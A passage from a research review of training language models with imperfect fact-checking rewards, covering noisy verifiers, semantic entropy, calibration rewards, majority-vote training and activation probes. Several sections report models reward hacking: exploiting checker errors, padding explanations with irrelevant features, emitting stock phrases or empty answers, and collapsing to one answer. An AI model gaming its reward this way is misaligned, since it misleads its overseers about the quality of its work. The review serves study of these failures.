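Before training, the weak checker wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the new credits were wrong, because the model increasingly gained reward from the checker's mistakes. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points in medicine.

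The panel is an imperfect reference. On a separate set of medical answers, it scored 80.5 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, only a little above the weak checker's 76.3. The weak checker may therefore have been right in some of the cases counted as "wrong" credits. But the decline also appeared on HealthBench, an outside test that uses criteria written by doctors. With the weak checker, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong checker, it ended at 0.316.

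The checkers' mistakes resemble those of fact-checkers. In 36% of the 53,447 cases where a checker wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A fact-checker makes the same mistake when it accepts a sentence that says Einstein won the Nobel Prize but gives a false reason for it. In another 35% of cases, the checker credited something the answer had only implied or had not properly explained, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or an answer that only matched the general topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was much the same for both checkers, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

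Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no panel. They gave the model the rubric, had it write answers, and compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. These probabilities move closer together as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak checker, they stopped converging partway through training. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. This is consistent with the limits proved by Moya and colleagues, which rule out a guarantee for every possible case but allow a signal that works in some.

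Accuracy fell even with the strong checker. When the panel models judged medical answers without a rubric, their average rating for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 out of 7, while completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63. They preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts. The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Answers nearly tripled in length, and the number of false claims rose with the total number of claims.

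### Damage against an exact reference

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true quality of every answer. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The program works out which features were enough to determine the decision, then scores the explanation on whether it cites the relevant ones and leaves out the rest.

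The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this exact score and against deliberately flawed checkers, and recorded the exact score throughout. Where the table gives two figures, they are from separate runs.

| Checker used for the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 |
| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Missing one access rule | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model as judge | 0.87 |
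| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.71 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.69 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | 0.67, 0.64 |

The last two checkers score answers too high on average, and the model learned to exploit both by citing extra features. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. The sufficiency checker reported 0.94 for the run that ended at 0.67. Meta's factuality reward had a similar weakness, because true but irrelevant claims could raise the score.

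The checker that scored only the decision failed in a different way. It gave almost every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no training signal. The checker with a missing rule often gave the wrong score, but it usually ranked the explanations correctly and did no clear harm.

Despite the study's title, random errors did about as much damage as optimistic ones here. With errors on 15% or more of the features, the model ended below its starting score. Each explanation involves ten features, so a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compare the damage with how badly each checker ranked answers, measured as the chance that it preferred the worse of two answers multiplied by the share of training steps that carried a signal. For the same value of this measure, optimistic checkers did 2.3 times as much damage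 as pessimistic ones (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3).

A second implementation confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten replication runs, and clearly in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

Developers could measure a fact-checker's ranking errors before training. They could write biographies with known mistakes and padding, and count how often the checker ranks the worse of two higher. This would cost far less than a training run, though it would only test the kinds of mistake they thought to include.

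### Evidence that noisy checkers are tolerable

Several studies have found that models learn well from quite unreliable rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write code and randomly changed the verdicts of the unit tests. When the altered verdicts passed 5% of wrong programs and failed 5% of correct ones, the best average reward during training was 0.892. With both rates at 30%, it was 0.869. With both at 50%, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, but the best reward was 0.781. Much of the score therefore probably came from what the model could already do. Each setting had essentially one run.

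Gupta and Joshi cite an even larger effect in mathematics. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5 7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But tolerance varies between models, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

The damage also depends on how the errors are spread. In the study by Plesner and colleagues, errors that affected whole groups of answers lowered performance by less than 2 points at rates up to 15%, while errors on 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points. Replacing a checking model of 30 billion parameters with one of 4 billion did much more damage than fairly high rates of artificial noise, lowering the best reward from 0.871 to 0.704.

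Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that models can learn from data with entirely wrong labels. They found that some of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. Models trained on labels that were actually wrong did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. Human annotators' mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12% on a task where models turn questions into database queries.

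Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible, because the studies used different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards at random, as did Lv and colleagues. In the mathematics experiments by Zhu and Kang, the wrong labels were the model's own wrong answers, so training reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make. The equivalent for factual questions would be a checker that shares the model's errors, such as the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity.

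Some systematic errors are harmless because the model doesn't find a way to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang (2026) in which gaps in unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems. Over 800 steps, the model didn't produce more wrong programs that passed because of the gaps. But models sometimes find very simple exploits. One judge too readily rewarded text that looked like reasoning, and the model trained against it came to write just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Another judge accepted empty answers, and five of ten training runs collapsed, most of them to empty answers.

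### How far this applies to factual claims

The evidence that noise is tolerable comes mainly from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The rubric study is closer to factual writing, but its checkers mainly judged whether an answer contained the required content. The access-rule study is about explanations of decisions that a program can fully analyse.

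The argument about s − f and the limits on training records don't depend on the subject. The reassuring results about random noise are less likely to apply to fact-checking, because fact-checkers' errors are often systematic. These errors depend on whether a claim is easy to look up, how the answer is worded and what kind of text it is.

The direction of a checker's errors also matters. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances. Training against a checker like this mostly teaches a model to leave out true claims that are hard to confirm, which makes answers less detailed but not less true. Binary RAR uses a checker with the opposite bias, which passes anything it can't contradict. Training with it still reduced hallucination, even as measured by a checker that required support for each claim, so in that run the model didn't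 exploit missing evidence enough to cancel the benefit. One reason may be that prompts usually fix the subject, so a model can't switch to obscure people to earn a higher reward.

A checker can also get worse as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which a checker without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. These tests compared different models and involved no training, so they don't show how fast a checker would get worse during a run. Fact-checkers for long answers also work without reference answers, although many can search for evidence.

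If the reward is all-or-nothing, even random checker errors weaken the training signal more as answers get longer. Suppose a checker judges each claim independently, catching 80% of false claims and wrongly flagging 5% of true ones. An answer with 20 true claims passes only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. If one of the 20 is false, the answer passes 7.5% of the time. The average rewards differ by 28 percentage points, compared with 100 for a perfect checker. If the reward is instead the share of claims that pass, the same checker preserves 75% of the difference a perfect checker would give.

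## The model's own uncertainty as a substitute for fact-checking

A model asked the same question several times tends to repeat its answer if it has learned the fact and to change it if it is guessing. Developers can therefore look for false answers by comparing the replies, without searching for evidence. This takes much less work than fact-checking, but it misses errors that the model repeats every time.

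SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) looks for contradictions between a model's answers to the same question. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucination in 2024, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that semantic entropy detects only confabulations, which are hallucinations in which the model makes up an answer that could easily have been different.

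### Semantic entropy step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is guessing when it gives the birth year of an obscure novelist. The developer samples ten answers, with enough randomness for them to differ. A small language model then groups the answers by meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so it groups "1931" with "She was born in 1931". Seven answers give 1931, two give 1934 and one gives 1928.

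The last step is to calculate the entropy. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability p of each group is its share of the answers:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if they were all different. The developer flags answers that score above a chosen threshold. The calculation doesn't use the true birth year, so the score is 0.80 whichever answer is right.

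Sampling ten answers to each of 300 questions produces 3,000 short answers per checkpoint. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, or about six instead of ten. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the samples already exist, because the policy generates several answers to every prompt. Checking long answers takes more samples. For a biography with 20 claims, a developer could turn each claim into a question and sample ten replies to each, which makes 200 short answers.

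### How well it detects errors

Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *The Illusion of Progress* used a model judge to label answers right or wrong, and measured an AUROC of 0.76 for semantic entropy on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 on Mistral 7B. Simple measures based on answer length did about as well.

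*BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for a set of measures modelled on SelfCheckGPT. Its own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, reached 0.82. Semantic entropy was a baseline for the paper's own detector, which is a reason for caution about its low score, but the result suggests that performance depends heavily on the questions.

One reason for the variation is how often a model repeats the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. This nearly follows from the definition, since answers that all agree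 have the lowest possible entropy. Asking the model whether its answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, against 0.67 to 0.85 on the others.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Semantic entropy therefore misses a greater share of larger models' errors. A second model could expose many of these errors, because different models rarely share them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a self-consistent error.

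Training can make this weakness worse even as it reduces the number of errors. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and on 10 of those 40 it gives the same wrong answer every time. Semantic entropy can flag at most the other 30, a detection rate of 75%. If training removes 25 of those 30, 15 errors remain, and semantic entropy can flag at most 5 of them, or 33%.

In long answers, one false statement can make the next ones look certain. If a model has written that a novelist was born in Lyon, its later samples may all agree that she went to school there. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this on four Qwen3 models, released in 2025, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. The four models made 10,900 of these follow-on claims and only 2,858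 first ones. These figures cover only false claims, so semantic entropy could still separate true claims from false ones if it also falls for true claims later in an answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number, and training can reward it for stating the right one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

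reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when q = p, so the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, and a stated confidence of 100% gives 0.20.

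Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an answer given with an honest confidence of 60% would earn −0.24 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. Another common score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has the same problem even with the bonus for being right, because the honest answer would still earn less on average, about −0.07, than the deliberately wrong one.

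*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids the problem by training only the stated confidence. The model writes its answer first, and that answer stays fixed while training adjusts the confidence that follows.

The table shows calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The baseline for RLCR is ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and for Rewarding Doubt it is the model before training.

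| Reward | Test questions | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | HotpotQA, used in training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| RLCR | Six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Rewarding Doubt | TriviaQA, used in training | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Rewarding Doubt | MedQA, medical questions | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Rewarding Doubt | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The RLCR model was Qwen2.5 7B, and the Rewarding Doubt model was Llama 3 8B. Calibration improved most on the kind of question used in training and did not improve on CommonsenseQA.

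The share of wrong answers hardly changed. On HotpotQA it was 37.9% with RLCR and 37.0% with ordinary training, and on TriviaQA it was 36.9% both before and after Rewarding Doubt. These rewards reduce hallucination only by stopping the model from presenting its doubtful answers as fact. A developer could then have the model abstain whenever its confidence is below a chosen level.

A model's stated confidence can replace fact-checking only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which calibration error doesn't measure. A model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA question and got 62% of them right would have a calibration error of zero. AUROC does measure this difference. On HotpotQA, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.69 after RLCR, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training. On TriviaQA, Rewarding Doubt raised it from 0.59 to 0.86, so one stated number from the trained model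 did slightly better than agreement between repeated answers from the original model, which reached 0.82.

Both rewards still depend on a check, because c comes from comparing the answer with a known one. With an imperfect checker, the model would learn to state its chance of passing the check. For example, if the checker catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, an answer with a 60% chance of being right passes 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65% of the time, so stating 65% confidence maximizes the expected reward.

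### Rewarding agreement without known answers

Some researchers reward agreement among a model's answers instead of checking them against an answer key. In majority voting, the policy answers a question several times, and the answers that match the most common one get a reward of 1. With the novelist's ten birth years, the seven answers of 1931 would get 1 and the others 0. In standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantages would be about +0.65 for the 1931 answers and −1.53 for the others, even if the true year was 1928. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) similarly uses low semantic entropy as the training goal, on the grounds that it goes with higher accuracy. But that relationship may not last once training rewards agreement directly.

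Such rewards often help at first. If a model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions but a single sample is right on 60%, making the common answer more frequent can raise accuracy towards 70%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes makes a model converge on always giving its most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5 7B on competition maths and found that agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with this reward than in training with known answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

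With longer training, the model can start giving the same answer to unrelated questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 3B answered "0" to questions about preparing a sugar solution and about the top speed of a wheel. Its reasoning contained the right answer in both cases, but it earned the full reward because all its samples ended in "0".

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why this happens when training uses many questions. Earlier experiments by He and colleagues had been stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In Ding's simplified model, every question has two possible answers, and training adjusts some parameters that affect one question and one that affects them all, such as a general preference for a particular answer. With more questions, each one gets a smaller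 share of the training, so the model stays undecided on them for longer. The shared preference meanwhile grows at the same rate as before and has more time to take over. Collapse begins when

number of questions × λ² × G > about 2.6

where λ is the strength of the shared preference's effect on each question, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model starts by giving its preferred answer 62% of the time, G is about 0.51. The limit is then about 500 questions for λ = 0.1 and 125 for λ = 0.2.

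Ding also trained a small language model in this way. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Rewarding the model for using a wider range of answers stopped the general drift towards one answer, but the model then collapsed in a different way and accuracy still suffered.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more optimistic and tries to explain when majority votes can replace verified rewards. Its explanation depends on whether the voting errors in a batch of questions have something in common. Errors that push the model in different directions would partly cancel out, whereas a tendency to answer "0" pushes it in the same direction every time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that developers can use to intervene during training when correct answers start to disappear from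 the votes. Even with this safeguard, the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

### Tying consistency to the truth

A policy rewarded only for agreement can become consistent without becoming correct, so some methods also use a limited amount of outside information.

The final answer is one source of such information. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) found that in two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, nearly 70% of the hallucinations behind wrong answers concerned facts that the model got right when asked separately. The model's other rollouts may well state such facts correctly. In the paper's method, the policy judges whether each reasoning step agrees with its other rollouts, and rollouts with a correct final answer count for more. Training then gives more credit to steps that agree.

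The effect on hallucination was small. On HaluEval, Qwen3 4B scored 52.4% with this method and 51.1% with ordinary GRPO. FSPO, which compares each sentence with supplied evidence, reached 54.3%.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a policy to write long answers by rewarding it for stating facts that its starting model already knew. The reward relies on fact-checking done before training, though they describe it as free of outside retrieval during training. The starting model answers each prompt eight times, and a checker compares the claims with Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist for the prompt. The researchers also train a small truthfulness model on the supported and refuted claims, and it then estimates whether a new claim is true without looking anything up.

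During reinforcement learning, the factual part of the reward is

¼ × share of the checklist covered correctly + ¼ × share of covered items that are correct + ½ × average truthfulness score

Suppose an answer gets 6 of 10 checklist facts right, contradicts 1 and leaves out 3, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.7. It earns 0.15 + 0.21 + 0.35 = 0.71. Smaller terms reward general quality and the right format and penalise excessive length.

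These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B, starting from the version that had only been pretrained. Recall counts 64 supported claims as complete.

| Training | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| FActScore as the reward | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| Model's own judgement of its claims | 52.0% | 71.8% | 23.2% | 8.6% |
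| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

The checklist made answers more detailed, and the truthfulness model made them more accurate. On LongFact, the combined reward mostly added detail and raised precision by only 2 points. The high preference rates are less impressive because the original model had not been trained to follow instructions.

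Computing the reward took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore, after a one-off preparation of 20 hours. Because the checklist and the truthfulness model stay fixed, the policy can't make a false claim acceptable by repeating it. But the truthfulness model learned from the starting model's claims, and it may become less accurate as the policy's claims change. As with any other checker, the policy could also learn to exploit the truthfulness model's mistakes. In these runs, the separate tests with retrieved evidence confirmed that accuracy had improved.

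Li and colleagues also tested Intuitor, which uses a model's own confidence as the reward and needs no labels. On an already fine-tuned version of the model, it raised FActScore from 48.7% to 52.7% and left recall on LongFact almost unchanged. Confidence rewards can thus bring small gains without immediate collapse, but this run doesn't show what would happen with longer training.

### Stating uncertainty inside long answers

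*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, also does its fact-checking before training. To build the training examples, VeriScore labels the reliability of each reasoning step, and GPT-5 revises the answers to match the labels. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this revision raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer itself, so it needs no fact-checker during use.

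Besides the two fact-checking rewards, the study compared this method with training to abstain. The scores combine precision and detail and are averages over five benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| Graded VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
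| Reliability labels and revised answers | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Further training with the 14B model as a teacher raised the 4B model's score to 66.1 and the 8B model's to 70.6. Abstention scored worst, because refusing to give a long answer withholds many facts at once.

Most of the gain depended on combining the labels with the revised answers. When Qwen3 14B learned the labels but kept its original answers, it averaged 68.0, hardly better than no training. With revised answers but no labels, it averaged 69.7, compared with 73.1 for both together. The labels directly affect what the trained model writes, as its answers became longer when the researchers switched some labels from "unreliable" to "reliable" and shorter when they did the opposite. After training, the Qwen models' answers were 56–63% shorter.

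The comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, GPT-5 wrote the revised answers, so the model learned from a much stronger model, whereas the fact-checking rewards only scored the model's own attempts. Second, VeriScore supplied the labels and measured the results, so a true claim that it wrongly rejects would count as an error in both the labels and the results. The graded reward also has the second advantage, but Binary RAR does not.

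Giving the model retrieved documents raised its biography score much more than teaching it to judge its own reliability. Without documents, Qwen3 8B scored 39.9 untrained and 49.7 after training on the labels and revised answers. With documents, the untrained model scored 84.4 and the trained one 86.5.

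## Probes on internal activations as rewards

Repeated sampling and stated confidence both estimate a model's uncertainty from what it writes. A probe instead uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Training a probe still requires fact-checking a sample of answers, but only once. After that, scoring an answer takes little more computation than running the model over it.

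### How to train a probe

The developer has the model write some answers, pays a careful checker to label the claims in them, and saves the model's activations at each claim. A small classifier then learns to predict the labels from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

probability that the claim is false = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one token (a word or piece of a word), w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Real models have thousands of activations per token. If there were only two, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −1, the sum would be 0.9 and the probability 71%. Training the probe changes only w and b, so the model itself stays the same.

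A probe has no access to outside sources, so it works only if the model's activations already differ between true and false claims. It also learns any mistakes the checker made in labeling its training data.

### Detecting invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still generating text. They chose these entities because each has a clear beginning and end, so every token can have a label. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the entities using web search. Only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so training gradually shifted to scoring each entity by the token the probe rated most likely to be hallucinated.

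These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on LongFact:

| Method | AUROC | Detection rate at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

The advantage was smaller on some short questions. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored 0.92 and semantic entropy 0.91.

Even the best probe makes many mistakes. If an answer contains 100 entities and 20 are invented, the probe would catch about 14 of the invented ones but also flag 8 real ones. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop a model from giving doubtful answers, reducing hallucination meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

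The labels were also noisy. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The same process labelled the test answers, so the probes' real accuracy is uncertain. Probes of this kind can also miss false relationships between real things, as in "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which contains no invented entity.

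### A signal from pretraining

Gao, Chen and colleagues found in *H-Neurons* (December 2025) that a classifier could predict hallucination from fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, the units that produce many of its activations. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions that a model got right every time or wrong every time. They then used a sparse classifier, which gives most neurons a weight of zero, to select the most useful ones. On new TriviaQA questions, it was right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

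They then applied the same classifiers to the pretrained versions of the models, before any instruction tuning. The classifiers still separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance in all six models, so the signal that a probe uses can exist before fine-tuning. Pretraining text carries no true/false labels, but models apparently still develop internal differences between facts they can recall and answers they make up.

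However, these neurons may reflect a general tendency to comply with the user rather than falsehood specifically. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, drop correct answers under pressure and follow harmful instructions.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the detection result on two small models but found that the chosen neurons were not special. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three question sets were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected, and no neuron appeared in all three selections. This matters little for a probe, which only needs to predict well, but more for attempts to stop hallucination by switching neurons off. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%.

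A probe also works best on the kind of text it was trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured an average AUROC of 0.78 when training and test questions came from the same field and 0.56 when they came from different ones. Some of their fields, such as judging the sentiment of financial news or finding vulnerabilities in code, involve little factual recall, so the drop between two factual subjects may be smaller. Obeso and colleagues also found that, when tested on long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. A developer who wants to reward accurate biographies should therefore train the probe on labeled claims from long answers, even though trivia questions are cheaper to grade.

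### Features as Rewards, step by step

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes as a reward for reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

To collect labels, the researchers had Gemma write about 77,000 long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from them and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported. The rest lacked enough evidence or received conflicting verdicts. Gemma then tried to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of these attempts. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, but 69% of the retractions withdrew it.

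Four probes were trained on these labels, and they handle different steps of the process. In one published example, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005. The Commission did block it, but in 2019.

The localisation probe finds where each claim begins and ends by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the previous token. The classification probe then estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination, and flags the claim if that probability is 0.7 or above.

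The policy receives the flagged claim in a separate conversation and maintains, corrects or retracts it. In the Siemens case it retracted the claim, writing that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005. During training, the policy writes 32 such responses to each flagged claim, and the training algorithm compares their rewards with one another.

The other two probes supply the reward. One estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error, and the other the probability that a retraction withdrew the right part. Retractions are easier, so their reward is the probe's score minus an adjustable penalty, all multiplied by 0.65. The penalty rises when the policy retracts too often. With a penalty of 0.1, a retraction scored at 0.9 receives (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52, less than a correction scored at 0.6. The original Gemma also screens the responses, giving unreadable ones −0.2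 and vague ones 0.

During training, all four probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the policy has written. The policy's own activations don't affect the score, so it can raise its reward only by changing its words. Experiments by Obeso and colleagues suggest that this setup loses little accuracy. When their probes detected invented entities in other models' answers, AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's answers.

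### What the rewards cost

Each training step used 32,768 scored responses. Prasad and colleagues calculated the cost of the first 300 steps in two ways:

probes: 12.43 hours × 128 GPUs × $2.40 per GPU-hour = $3,818

Gemini with search: 32,768 × 300 × $35 per 1,000 requests = $344,064

The probes cost roughly 0.04 cents per reward, compared with 3.5 cents for Gemini, which made them about 90 times cheaper. The Gemini estimate covers only search fees, so the full cost of the same number of rewards would be higher. However, training might need fewer rewards if they were more accurate.

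Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* blog post gives different figures of about $2,500 for 360 steps, and only 3 to 5 steps with the Gemini judge on the same budget. These are inconsistent with each other if one step with the judge costs $1,147, as the paper calculates, because $2,500 would then pay for only about two. The paper's $3,818 would pay for 3.3 steps, and extending it to 360 steps gives about $4,600, enough for four. The blog's "3 to 5 steps" and its ratio of about 90 both match the paper, while the $2,500 looks like an earlier or narrower estimate. The paper's figure is the better one to use because the paper shows the calculation.

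Neither figure includes the cost of the labels. Gemini checked claims in batches of ten, so checking 5 million claims twice took about a million requests, or roughly $35,000 at the same search price. Grading 660,000 repairs in separate requests would add about $23,000. With these included, a first training run costs about $62,000, still five or six times cheaper than using the judge for every reward. The full 90-fold saving applies only to later runs that reuse the probes.

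### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucination on 999 test questions. It describes the trained model working together with the probes. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible repairs, and the system inserts one into the answer right after the claim. The model then continues writing from there. These are averages over three training runs, calculated from the paper's detailed results:

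| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With repairs inserted into the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting repaired claims | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in how the model writes unaided. This is the fairest figure to compare with fact-checking rewards such as Binary RAR, which cut Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate by 39% without helping the model as it answered, although the models and tests differ. Goodfire's smaller effect is unsurprising because its reward scored only the repairs, not the answers themselves. The model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce hallucinations by writing less. Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time.

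The 35 points come from the model hallucinating less after a repair. A model that has just withdrawn an invented court case is less likely to add an invented judge and date, and it may become more careful in general. Much of this effect requires no training. According to Goodfire, inserting the original model's own repairs reduced later hallucination by 24.9 points. Including the few claims that the original model repaired successfully, the overall reduction without training was about 31%.

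The last 13 points come from the evaluation no longer counting a false claim if the next sentence properly corrects or retracts it, even though the claim stays in the text. In some successful corrections, the model replaces an invented detail with something general. For example, one answer gave a traffic accident on a particular motorway as a possible cause of severe blood loss. The correction dropped the accident and named internal bleeding and dehydration as typical causes of low blood volume.

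Reinforcement learning contributed more than imitation. Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on the labelled repairs, though they tested this model in only one run. With the same probes and inserted repairs, it reached 39%, but without them it hallucinated as much as the original.

The probes were also more effective for selecting repairs than scores written by Gemma itself. When the original model wrote 256 repairs for each flagged claim, selecting among them with the probes resolved 34% of the false claims caught, compared with 22% using Gemma's written scores. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the policy hallucinate more. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use information in its activations. For example, it also has to write fiction, where inventing things is correct, and earlier training may have rewarded confident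 answers.

### Accuracy in use

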